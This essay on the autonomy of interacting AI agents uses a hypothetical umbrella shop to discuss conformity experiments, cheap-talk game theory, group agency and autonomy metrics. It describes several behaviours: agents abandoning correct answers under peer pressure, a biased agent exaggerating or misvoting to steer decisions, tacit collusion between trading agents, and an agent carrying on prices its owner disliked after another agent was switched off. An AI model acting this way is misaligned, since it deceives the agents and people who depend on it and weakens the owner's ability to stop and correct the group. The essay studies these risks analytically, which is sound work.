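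Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), hold that social ties can support autonomy as well as undermine it. People learn from parents, teachers and friends how to judge for themselves. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) similarly argues that acting in a group limits an artificial agent's autonomy but can also give it powers and resources that increase it. If the advertising agent regularly asks why a cut should be 30 percent and not 10, the pricing agent may decide better than it would alone.

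Relational accounts differ over which relationships are compatible with autonomy. Marina Oshana, like Pettit, uses the example of a slave, and argues that he is not autonomous even if he sincerely endorses his life. The shop's agents would not be autonomous on her account either, even if they never exchanged a message. For Andrea Westlund, autonomy depends on whether a person is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Someone who defers to her husband in everything may be autonomous if she can consider why she does so, but not if she can only repeat what he wants. On this view, constant contact with other agents supports an agent's autonomy when they demand reasons and undermines it when they only send instructions.

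The analogy with people fails when it relies on what an agent says about itself. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) interviewed two models about cases in which other agents' answers had swayed them. Llama3-70B's responses acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2-72B's denied it in 253 of 260. A model's explanation of a decision can therefore leave out its cause, so passing Westlund's test in conversation proves little. Christman's test has a similar problem, since rereading the exchange exposes the agent to the same messages again.

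Dworkin's and Christman's accounts, like Mele's story of Beth, assume a person with earlier attitudes. An agent that starts each task from a page of instructions may have few of these. But agents are easier to study than people in one respect. Although nobody can replay a woman's week without her doctor's advice, an owner can restore a saved copy of the pricing agent, delete one message and run it again.

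### Varying the message

A tester can give an agent the same task each time, vary or remove another agent's message, and check whether the first agent's own aim explains any change in what it does.

Suppose the shop has already paid for its umbrellas and has 20 days left to sell them. At 20 euros it sells 10 a day, and at 14 euros it sells 18. A dealer will take the leftovers at 4 euros each. With 400 umbrellas in stock, the full price brings in 4,800 euros (200 × 20 + 200 × 4) and the lower price brings in 5,200 (360 × 14 + 40 × 4), so the cut earns the shop 400 euros more. With only 200 in stock, the shop would sell them all at either price, making 4,000 euros at full price but only 2,800 after the cut. A shop that aims for profit therefore has a reason to cut the price in the first case and a reason not to in the second.

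The tester gives the pricing agent these sales figures, but the agent learns the stock count only from the stock agent's message. The tester sends each version of the message to 50 fresh copies of the agent. The table shows made-up results for three different pricing agents, as the percentage of copies that cut the price to 14 euros.

| Message from the stock agent | Agent that weighs messages | Agent that obeys them | Agent that ignores them |
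|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 400 umbrellas, no request | 92 | 10 | 2 |
| 400 umbrellas, asks for the cut | 94 | 98 | 2 |
| 200 umbrellas, no request | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 200 umbrellas, asks for the cut | 10 | 96 | 2 |

Removing the message is not enough to test whether an agent still decides for itself. Compared with no message, a message that reports 400 umbrellas and makes a request raises the share of cuts by 86 percentage points in the first agent and by 92 in the second. The message strongly influences both agents, and the owner could not tell them apart from a log of such messages.

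Varying the content of the stock agent's message shows how the three agents differ. Changing the count from 200 to 400 raises the first agent's share of cuts by an average of 86 points, while adding a request raises it by only 4. For the second agent, the count makes a difference of 2 points and the request a difference of 88. The first agent bases its decision on the information in the message, while the second mostly does what it is asked. The third agent hardly responds to anything in the message, including a count that should have changed its decision.

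An agent can have a good reason to follow an unexplained request. If the stock agent's last 30 requests all increased profit, deferring to it may be sensible. The tester can change that history so the earlier requests lost money. An agent that was deferring because of the history should then defer less often.

Other versions can test the filters. The tester can give the pricing agent warehouse records that contradict the message and see whether it checks them, or attach a threat to an obviously false count. The tester can also present the same claim without a sender, as Hu and Qu did, to see whether the pricing agent trusts the stock agent in particular or follows any text it reads. The tester should judge the pricing agent's reasons by how its prices change with the facts, since its explanations may be unreliable.

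*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends a related comparison between how often agents criticise work alone and how often they do so in a group. It also warns that conformity may change when agents face real stakes, incomplete information and competing goals. The owner would therefore do better to test the pricing agent in a copy of the shop, with its real records and long message history, than to give it a quiz.

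### Experiments on conformity

Most published experiments use quizzes. They follow the psychologist Solomon Asch, who showed in the 1950s that people often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the group has given it. Weng and colleagues adapted this idea in BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. They tested 11 models, first alone and then after six other agents had given scripted answers.

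In one version, the six agents simply gave a wrong answer. In a second, they first answered several earlier questions correctly, which might build trust. In a third, they answered the earlier questions wrongly and then gave the right answer. Averaged over the largest model from each of five series, the models got wrong 23.5 percent of the questions they had answered correctly alone in the first version, 31.3 percent in the second and 47.2 percent in the third. Individual models varied widely. In the first version, the figure was 10 percent for Llama3.1-405B and 95.3 percent for the much smaller Qwen2-7B.

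BenchForm counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one, even if the model did not choose the answer its peers gave. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, also recorded which answer the models switched to. They tested 23 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. When four scripted peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models adopted it on 22.8 percent of the broad-knowledge questions they had answered correctly alone. The rate was 54.8 percent on hard science questions and 71 percent on factual questions without answer options. When models abandoned their answers, they switched to the peers' answer 84 to 89 percent of the time, so they were not just changing their minds at random.

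Some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to give up. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. When four peers disagreed, models still gave up 14.7 percent of these answers on the broad-knowledge questions and 34.4 percent on the science questions.

Whether a model adopts its peers' answers also depends on who the peers are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models wrong answers from seven peers. With no group labels, the models adopted 13.3 percent of these answers. They adopted 16.7 percent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. Some of the groups were real, such as AI systems and humans, but others were only labels, Blue and Green. An agent that pursued its own aim would have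 no reason to treat an answer differently because of such a label.

Researchers have tried several ways to make models less prone to conform:

| Change | Effect on resisting wrong peers | Cost or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to be an independent thinker (Weng and colleagues) | Llama3-70B stayed correct in both versions with earlier rounds on 40 percent of the questions it had got right alone, up from 28.6 | The wording must encourage critical thinking without excessive suspicion |
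| Asking it to double-check its answer (Weng and colleagues) | Llama3-70B lost 22.8 percent of its correct answers to trusted peers, down from 44.4 | Qwen2-72B got worse, from 30.5 to 45 percent |
| Asking it to reflect before answering (Hussain and Nielbo) | Models kept 7.9 points more of their correct answers | They accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections from peers who were right |
| Asking it to reason step by step (Soffer and colleagues) | Adoption of wrong answers from unlabelled peers fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent | Small effects of the colour labels remained |
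| Asking it to reason step by step, on questions it can work out (Hussain and Nielbo) | Models kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers | None; they also accepted 9.6 points more corrections |

Reasoning helped both ways only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the models could often work out the answer themselves. On questions that depend on recall, it made no clear difference. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model needs some way to check an answer without relying on its peers. They expect looking the answer up to work even better, but they have not tested this. Their conclusion suggests that giving the shop's pricing agent access to the warehouse records would make it more independent than telling it to think for itself.

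Using a larger model is not a safe substitute for such a check. Weng and colleagues found that larger models made more independent decisions, but Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and conformity across their 23 models. Accuracy was a better guide, since more accurate models conformed less on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

None of these experiments tested the leading models of autumn 2026, and unlike the shop's agents, the scripted peers could not answer questions or defend their claims. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent gives in to its peers. They are better evidence that an agent can abandon a better answer of its own to follow its peers, and that whether it does depends heavily on the task.

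### Agreement and stubbornness

Two agents can agree often without one conforming to the other. Suppose the stock agent asks for 100 price cuts in a month and the pricing agent makes 95 of them. If copies of the pricing agent that never saw the requests made 88 of the same cuts, the requests changed only about seven decisions. The two agents mostly agreed because they had the same sales figures and the same aim.

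Two agents can agree without influencing each other if they share blind spots, which also make one agent a weaker overseer of the other. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) cites earlier findings that models acting as judges share blind spots. If two such agents approve the same bad order, their agreement does not show that either has stopped deciding for itself.

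Refusing to change one's mind does not show autonomy either. Hussain and Nielbo use the psychologist Richard Willis's distinction between independence (judging each claim on its merits) and anticonformity (refusing to change position). An experiment in which the peers are always wrong cannot distinguish them, because both produce the right answer. They lead to different answers only when the peers are right, as when the stock agent correctly reports 400 umbrellas and the third agent in the test keeps the price at 20 euros.

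An agent can even abandon its own view because peers it distrusts share it. In the version of BenchForm where peers with a record of mistakes finally gave the right answer, models often dropped that answer although they had chosen it when alone. Distrust of the peers would explain this, but the long run of wrong answers may also have confused the models. The colour experiment gives clearer evidence, because a Blue model adopted only 4.2 percent of the wrong answers given by Green peers, compared with 13.3 percent without labels. Soffer and colleagues stress that the model was only discounting the other group, not checking facts.

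Other agents can steer an agent that always rejects their advice as easily as one that always follows it. If the pricing agent rejects whatever the advertising agent recommends, the advertising agent can keep the umbrella price high by recommending a cut.

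## Deciding whether to judge each agent or the group

Testing a single agent may mean testing the wrong thing. Suppose the owner had kept the channel between the shop's agents closed for the first week. The pricing agent set prices from its own sales figures, but had to wait for the owner to tell it how many umbrellas were left. Then the owner opened the channel. By the fourth week, the agents answer such questions among themselves without waiting for the owner. But the pricing agent no longer sets prices alone. The stock agent suggests a figure, the advertising agent adjusts it to suit the next campaign, and the pricing agent enters the result.

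The shop now depends less on its owner, while the pricing agent depends more on the other agents. Whether autonomy went up or down that month depends on whether we judge the shop as a whole or the pricing agent alone.

In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz propose a measure called "fulfillment", which is roughly the share of possible starting situations from which a robot reaches its goal without help. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool can score 1, though it can do almost nothing else. A team can reach goals that no member could reach alone, so its score may be high even when every member's is low. But adding robots can also slow the work down. For example, when robots search for pucks and carry them to a home area, many of them try to enter the same space.

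### A team that decides like one agent

A mathematical result underlies the idea that free communication can turn several agents into one. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) studies teams whose members want only what is best for the team. At every step, each agent observes something, may send a message, and then acts. The team receives one reward that depends on the situation and on everyone's actions together. Messages arrive instantly and without errors.

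In the first of the proof's two steps, Pynadath and Tambe show that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, no policy earns more than truthfully telling everyone everything. Agents that know everything can work out what each of them would have said and done under any other policy, even one with silences or lies, and take the same actions. Full honesty therefore earns at least as much reward as any other policy.

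When agents share everything, they all have the same history of observations. The team then faces the same problem as a single planner who receives all the observations and chooses all the actions, even though no such planner need exist. Any plan for that planner can be translated into a plan for the team that produces the same actions.

The reduction can make planning much easier. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the problem. For a problem in P, a computer can find the answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. For NP, it can check a proposed answer within that kind of limit. For PSPACE, the same kind of limit applies to the memory needed to find the answer, but the computation may take a very long time. For NEXP, even checking a proposed answer may take exponential time. "Complete" marks the hardest problems in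 a class. The table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results for deciding whether some plan earns at least a given reward within a set number of steps.

| What the agents can observe | No messages, or messages that may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole situation | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents see the whole situation only together | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
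| Even together, the agents see only part of it | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No agent sees anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Messages make no difference to agents that all see everything or all see nothing. They matter most in the second row, where each agent sees one part of the whole situation. If only the stock agent sees the warehouse and only the pricing agent sees rivals' prices, the shop is in one of the two middle rows. Even a P-complete problem may be impractical to solve, because the number of possible situations in a real shop is enormous.

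Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, first published in 2004, also classify the problem with free messages as P-complete, provided that the messages reveal the whole situation and the agents' observations are independent. When each message has a cost, the agents must also plan when to speak, and in the worst case the problem is as hard as it is without messages.

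Goldman and Zilberstein also found that if the agents together see everything and every message costs the same, the team can achieve the highest possible reward by reporting only what its members observe. Adding commitments, instructions or feedback cannot raise that reward. A team can therefore come to act as one agent through honest reports alone, without any agent giving orders. An owner who searched the shop's log for commands would find none and might wrongly conclude that there were four separate decision-makers.

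The theorems describe the best plan available to a team, and real agents may fall well short of it. They also don't require members to obey a leader, because each member can work out the common plan for itself.

### Two bits and one answer

A small game shows what happens to the individual members. Each of two agents privately sees the result of its own fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and then outputs 0 or 1. The pair scores 1 if both agents output the exclusive-or of the two bits (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match), and 0 otherwise.

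| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or | Score if both always output 0 | Score if both share their bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without messages, the best expected score is 0.5. Whatever the first agent outputs, the bit it didn't see is equally likely to make that output right or wrong. The first agent is therefore right half the time, so both agents can be right at most half the time. They reach this limit if both always output 0. If each agent instead outputs the bit it saw, the pair succeeds only when both bits are 0, and the expected score falls to 0.25.

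A message in only one direction doesn't help, because the agent that receives nothing is still right only half the time. With messages in both directions, the score is 1.

Now suppose an observer sees one agent's output and tries to infer the first bit. The output is no help, since a 0 or a 1 fits either value of the first bit equally well. The same is true of the second bit. But the two bits together determine the output completely. If A is the output and X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are the bits, then in the notation for shared information:

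I(A; X<sub>1</sub>) = I(A; X<sub>2</sub>) = 0 bits, and I(A; X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>) = 1 bit.

Neither agent's observation alone explains what it did, but the two observations together explain it fully. Both agents are still autonomous by Barber and Martin's definition, because each receives a fact, does its own calculation and would answer differently if its own bit had been different. But their decisions are no longer separate. The two outputs are always equal, so reporting them as two autonomous decisions would count one decision twice.

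The pair has also become more independent of everyone else. Before the channel opened, it could succeed every time only with help from an outsider who knew both bits. On Goodrich and colleagues' measure, the pair's fulfillment rises from 0.5 to 1 when the channel opens and drops back to 0.5 when it closes.

### When the agents want different things

The group can be treated as one decision-maker only if its agents share a goal. Four agents that the owner told to make a profit may meet this condition. The treatment fails if the owner rewards the stock agent for an empty warehouse and the pricing agent for profit, because the stock agent then has a reason to exaggerate.

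Economists call messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff "cheap talk". Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The sender can convey more information when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.

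Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through a version that fits the shop. Let θ be how full the warehouse is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The pricing agent picks a price cut, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and would ideally match it to θ. The stock agent would like a cut of θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. The boundaries between the ranges then follow the rule

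θ<sub>n+1</sub> = 2θ<sub>n</sub> − θ<sub>n−1</sub> + 4b.

With a bias of 0.1, the stock agent can credibly send only two reports, one for a warehouse less than 30 percent full and one for anything above that. The pricing agent responds to the lower range with a cut of 0.15 and to the higher with a cut of 0.65. At exactly 30 percent, the stock agent wants a cut of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. With any finer scale, it would misreport. Requiring the stock agent to be indifferent at every boundary between ranges shows that N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, where b is the bias.

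| Stock agent's bias (b) | Largest number of distinct credible reports |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (the message tells the pricing agent nothing) |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 7 |

The agents have the same permission to communicate in every row, but the amount of useful information they can exchange varies greatly. When their interests are directly opposed, they can't exchange any. Even agents with identical goals can be stuck in what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, where the receiver ignores every message, so the sender gains nothing by being accurate. Agents with an open channel between them therefore haven't necessarily merged into a single unit.

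The model concerns claims that the receiver can't check. If the pricing agent can read the warehouse records, exaggeration is pointless. A second sender may also help. Wolitzky describes a case in which two senders both know the truth and the receiver has a response that is bad for both of them. If the receiver threatens to use it whenever their reports disagree, it is an equilibrium for both senders to be honest. The pricing agent could also ask the customer agent for a count, and freeze the price whenever the two counts differed.

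Real language models may be less cautious than the receiver in this theory, who allows for the sender's bias. In the conformity experiments, some models gave up correct answers under very little pressure. A pricing agent that yields as easily might accept the exaggerated count in full. The two agents would then act together, but toward the stock agent's goal.

### Views that belong to the group

Agents can also form a group without merging. Suppose three of the shop's agents vote on whether to order 500 umbrellas. They agree that the shop should order if and only if demand is rising (P) and the supplier can deliver before the autumn rain (Q).

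| Voter | Is demand rising? (P) | Can the supplier deliver in time? (Q) | Order? (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stock agent | Yes | No | No |
| Advertising agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every voter is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". If the agents vote on the reasons and let the order follow from them, the shop buys umbrellas that two of the three voters think it shouldn't buy. If they vote directly on the order, the shop doesn't buy the umbrellas, and its decision contradicts its stated reasons.

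The pattern comes from the study of courts. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit gives an example in which a defendant should get a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or someone forced a confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and a third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial. But if the court votes on each fault separately, it rejects both by two to one and refuses the retrial. With the same three opinions, the outcome depends on whether the judges vote on the retrial itself or on each fault.

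Christian List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting, and the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises their result for panels of experts. For linked questions like these, no rule can meet all of these conditions: accept any consistent set of individual views, give every member equal weight, settle each claim in the same way from the members' views on that claim alone, and always produce complete and consistent group views. A group that must always be consistent has to give up one of these conditions, and it may end up holding a view that most of its members reject. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that such a group is an agent in its own right, because nobody can work out its view on each claim from its members' views on that claim.

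Several critics accept the arithmetic but dispute this conclusion. Flanagan (2017) argues that members' attitudes determine a group's intention according to a rule, such as majority voting. On this view, the inconsistent results show that group agency isn't rational in the way individual agency is, not that it is something over and above the members. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma, which found no sign of a break between a group's attitudes and its members', only a hint that people expect less rationality from majority voting than from an individual. The paper concludes that the dilemma matters for designing institutions but not for whether groups have minds.

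Another objection is that members can manipulate the procedure. In the shop's vote on reasons, the stock agent believes that demand is rising but opposes the order because of the delivery date. If it falsely votes that demand is not rising, that claim fails by two votes to one and the shop doesn't buy. Someone who regarded the shop as a single agent couldn't explain why it changed its mind about demand, but the stock agent's motives explain the change. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, and considers the joint activity of individuals who synchronise their intentions.

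These objections weaken the claim that a group has a mind, but the practical judgement doesn't depend on that claim. If the shop votes on reasons and buys the umbrellas, the owner did not choose the purchase and two of the three voters opposed it. A reviewer would have to look at the group and its voting rule, not just at each voter, to explain why the shop bought them.

List (2021) later compared group agents with AI systems. Both are non-human, goal-directed agents that affect society, and he tentatively argues that both might bear moral responsibility under certain conditions. He considers a stronger moral status only for artificial systems that became conscious, which he regards as very hypothetical. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to his paper, List would let regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers made it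 moral or somebody had agreed in advance to accept liability. The reply objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a liability agreement can plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

The voting example works only if the agents keep separate opinions. In Pynadath and Tambe's ideal team, members who shared all their evidence would have no reason to disagree about demand or delivery. So there are two different reasons to judge the group rather than each agent. Its members may no longer make separate decisions, or they may decide separately under a rule that produces a result most of them rejected.

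### Experiments on groups of language models

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use "emergent" for system behaviour that arises from interactions between the parts and that nobody can deduce from the individual parts. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, looked for such behaviour in populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a shared list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if not, and then saw each other's choice. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a larger population.

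The populations still settled on a single shared name. They also tended to favour particular names, even when agents tested alone showed no preference. For example, agents might choose A and B equally often at first, but after a mismatch switch from B to A slightly more readily than from A to B. Over many rounds, the population would usually settle on A. Testing only first choices would not reveal this bias, because it exists only in how agents react to a partner.

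Neither the experimenters nor any single agent chose the winning name for the population. But the agents were copies that differed in little except their memories, and a name in a matching game has no consequences. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) count the experiment as good evidence that conventions can arise without central control, but note how alike the agents were. They conclude that making each agent safe does not guarantee a safe population. The shop's owner might find that every agent treats complaints fairly when tested alone, but that the four have come to ignore complaints when working together.

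Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether a group of agents is more than a collection. Each agent names a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot message one another and learn only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl measured whether the agents' earlier behaviour, taken jointly, predicts what happens next in a way that no single agent's behaviour does. This is the same kind of information as in the two-bit game, where the two inputs together carry a bit that neither carries alone.

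Riedl randomly assigned groups of agents to three versions of the instructions. Groups with plain instructions showed strong joint patterns over time, but their members did little to adjust to one another. When each agent had a persona, the members developed stable differences. When the instructions also told them to think about what the others might do, the members began to complement one another in ways that served the goal.

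A sentence in the instructions could therefore make agents co-ordinate, which we might expect only an open channel to do. Because the groups co-ordinated in response to the experimenter's wording, their co-ordination does not show that they were independent. The shop's owner could learn from a high score on this measure that the agents act as a group, but not who is directing that group.

Larger simulations have produced other population-level effects. Lee and colleagues describe one with 10,000 agents in which opinions polarised, and a smaller one in which initially identical agents took on distinct roles. In market experiments, competing agents colluded and divided the market between them without being told to. Agents with competing goals can therefore act jointly, but joint action is much harder to assume in their case.

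### Copies of one model

Agents may also act alike because they are copies of the same model. Given the same input, the copies assign the same probabilities to their possible outputs. Suppose the pricing agent's model would cut the umbrella price in 90 percent of runs on this week's figures. Two copies that never communicate would make the same choice 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50 percent for two agents that tossed coins. An observer could easily mistake the extra agreement for the effect of messages.

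Goldman and Zilberstein's agents do something similar on purpose, sharing all their information while planning and then each acting on its own part of the plan. Training can have a comparable effect on copies of a model, because a single process has shaped how they all respond to later situations. In the two-bit game without messages, for example, both agents should always output the same digit, but they need some way to settle on which. If each picks 0 or 1 by a separate coin toss, their expected score is 0.25. Two copies with the same habit of picking 0 score 0.5 without having to agree on it first.

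Suppose 500 shops with 500 different owners all run agents built on one model. Heavy rain is forecast, every agent orders umbrellas within the hour, and the wholesaler runs out. No agent influenced another, so closing every channel between them would not have prevented the shortage. Darius and colleagues include both herding and tacit collusion among trading agents in their scenario of an AI-run electricity grid.

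An owner can find out where agreement comes from by making two changes. If the shop's agents agree less often when they can't message each other, messages were producing some of the agreement. If they agree less often when one of them runs on a different company's model, some of the agreement probably came from their common origin, though the new model may also be better or worse at the job. Any agreement that remains after both changes most likely comes from the agents having the same facts and the same aim.

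Copies of the same model can still be separate agents for some purposes. When a chess program plays itself, both sides run the same code and each tries to beat the other. Two copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller have different information and opposite goals, and either owner can switch off their own copy and leave the other running. But the copies should count as one agent in some respects, since they are likely to share blind spots and an update to the model may change all of them at once.

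### Where the decision is made

Lee and colleagues distinguish a society of agents from a single system or a mere tool of its operators by requiring four properties: objectives that belong to each agent, common rules, autonomy, and a large population with lasting interactions. By their standard, no full society of AI agents exists yet. The shop is far too small to qualify, but the properties of individual objectives and autonomy can still help in deciding whether to judge each agent or the group.

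Agents can receive goals from their users and signals from their surroundings and still be autonomous, as long as they "remain the primary locus of decision-making". Trading programs on a financial exchange don't meet this condition. They interact constantly, each for its own firm's profit, but they carry out strategies that people wrote beforehand. Lee and colleagues therefore call the exchange a society of firms.

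An agent has an individual objective if it could pursue that objective even against the other agents or the system. Traders who each want to maximise their own profit have individual objectives, even though those objectives are alike, because one trader's profit may be another's loss. Coding agents that work as a planner, an executor and a reviewer do not have individual objectives if all three exist only to produce the code, so Lee and colleagues treat the whole system as the smallest unit that acts independently.

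By this reasoning the shop is one unit, because its agents have no profit of their own to pursue at each other's expense. That seems right about whose interests the agents serve, but it would be too strict as a test of who decides, because an agent with executive autonomy can decide how to pursue a goal that isn't its own.

An agent or group is autonomous with respect to particular matters, so whether to judge one agent or the group can vary by matter, even within the same shop. If the customer agent grants a 12-euro refund without consulting anyone, we should judge that agent. If all four agents worked out an umbrella promotion together and none could have arrived at it from its own information, it makes more sense to judge the group. If each of the four worked for a different trader in a marketplace, we should start by judging them separately and look for evidence of collusion before treating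 them as one.

The choice of unit also affects what counts as being able to stop the agents. Suppose the owner dislikes the promotion and switches off the pricing agent. If the stock agent has access to the price list and has followed the discussion, it may keep applying the same prices. The owner has full control over each agent but much less over what the group does, unless the switch can stop all four at once.

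## Putting numbers on autonomy

An insurer that covers hundreds of AI-run shops can't read every message log, so it would like a single number for how autonomous each agent is. Researchers have proposed several formulas, but they can give the same agent completely different scores, because counting the messages an agent sends has little to do with measuring what determines its actions.

### Four scores and a total

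Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give each agent four scores, which run from 0 to 1:

- *Epistemic autonomy* is how far the agent's beliefs are independent of its human supervisor's: α<sup>E</sup> = 1 − I(B<sub>a</sub>; B<sub>h</sub>) / H(B<sub>a</sub>). B<sub>a</sub> and B<sub>h</sub> are the beliefs of the agent and the human. H is the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, in bits, and I is how much of it disappears once we know the human's beliefs. If the pricing agent is equally likely to hold any of four views about demand, H is 2 bits. If knowing the owner's view narrows the four to two equally likely ones, I is 1 bit and the score is 0.5.
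- *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the agent acts outside the set of actions the human would approve: α<sup>X</sup> = 1 − P(A<sub>a</sub> ∈ A<sub>app</sub>). An action is in that set if the human would choose it with a probability above 1/(2|A|), where |A| is the number of available actions. With five possible prices, the owner approves any price that they would pick more than 10 percent of the time.
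- *Evaluative autonomy* is the distance between how the agent and the human value outcomes, as a share of the largest possible distance: α<sup>D</sup> = ‖U<sub>a</sub> − U<sub>h</sub>‖ / max ‖U − U<sub>h</sub>‖. Suppose the owner values a profit at 1, breaking even at 0.5 and a loss at 0. An agent that differs only in valuing breaking even at 1 scores 0.33.
- *Social autonomy* is the share of messages that the agent starts by itself: α<sup>S</sup> = C<sub>self</sub> / (C<sub>self</sub> + C<sub>dir</sub> + 1). C<sub>self</sub> counts self-initiated messages in a fixed period and C<sub>dir</sub> counts those that a human directed. Adding 1 keeps the formula defined for an agent that sends nothing.

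Three of these names meant something different earlier. Castelfranchi's executive autonomy is freedom to choose the means, but here an agent that may set any price scores 0 if it always picks one the owner would approve. The evaluative score measures whether the agent's goals differ from the owner's, not whether they are its own, so an agent that has adopted the owner's aim as its own scores 0. Carabelea and colleagues said an agent had social autonomy if other agents could not impose behaviour on it, whereas Tibebu and Shemtaga say it does if it starts conversations.

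Another problem with the epistemic score is that it compares the agent's beliefs only with those of its human owner, so an agent that copies every belief from the stock agent could still score 1. The score also falls when the owner and the agent share beliefs only because they read the same sales report.

The total is a weighted average of the four scores. For example, a pricing agent might have an epistemic score of 0.5, an executive score of 0.1 and the same values as its owner. It sends 58 messages in a month, all on its own initiative. With equal weights, its total is as follows.

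| Score | Messaging allowed | Messaging barred |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Executive | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evaluative | 0 | 0 |
| Social | 58/59 = 0.98 | 0/1 = 0 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Opening the channel more than doubles the total, although the agent's prices, beliefs and aim are the same in both columns. The formula counts messages, so the agent has to use the channel to raise its score, but one message with any content is enough for a social score of 0.5. Fifty-eight messages containing only "good morning" would give a score of 0.98. The score would be the same if the owner read every message, although Tibebu and Shemtaga describe it as a measure of unsupervised interaction.

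Changing the weights doesn't remove the effect, because Tibebu and Shemtaga require every weight to be positive. With the weights from their hospital example (0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2), the total still rises from 0.18 to 0.38. Replies are also hard to classify, because when the pricing agent answers a question from the stock agent, no human directed the message, but the pricing agent didn't start the exchange. An agent that only answers questions could score nearly 1 or exactly 0, depending on how the analyst classifies its replies.

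To score a group, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply each agent's total by its number of outgoing channels relative to the best-connected agent's, then average the results. Communication therefore counts twice, once in each agent's total and again in the multiplier. An agent with no outgoing channels adds nothing to the group's index, even if it spends the shop's money at its own discretion.

### Predicting an agent from its own past

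An older family of measures, for self-determination, is based on Granger causality, a statistical test for whether one thing helps to predict another. The software manual *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis* explains that A "Granger causes" B if the past of A improves a prediction of B that already uses the past of B. The neuroscientist Anil Seth reversed this test to measure autonomy, first in *Measuring Autonomy by Multivariate Autoregressive Modelling* (2007) and then in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). His "G-autonomy" is how much an agent's own past improves a prediction of its future that already uses the pasts of everything outside it.

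To calculate it for the pricing agent, an analyst would fit two regression models to the price record. The first predicts each price from earlier messages, stock levels and rivals' prices. The second also uses the agent's own earlier prices. The score is

ln(error variance of the first model / error variance of the second).

If the agent's past adds nothing to the prediction, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. If it halves the error variance, the score is 0.69. Seth tried the measure on a simulation of predation, in which agents became more autonomous as they adapted through evolution. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) proposed a reformulation in their work on multivariate systems.

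Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, measure self-determination in bits. If S<sub>n</sub> is the agent's state at step n and E<sub>n</sub> is the state of its environment, their first measure is

A<sub>m</sub> = I(S<sub>n+1</sub>; S<sub>n</sub> | E<sub>n</sub>, …, E<sub>n−m</sub>).

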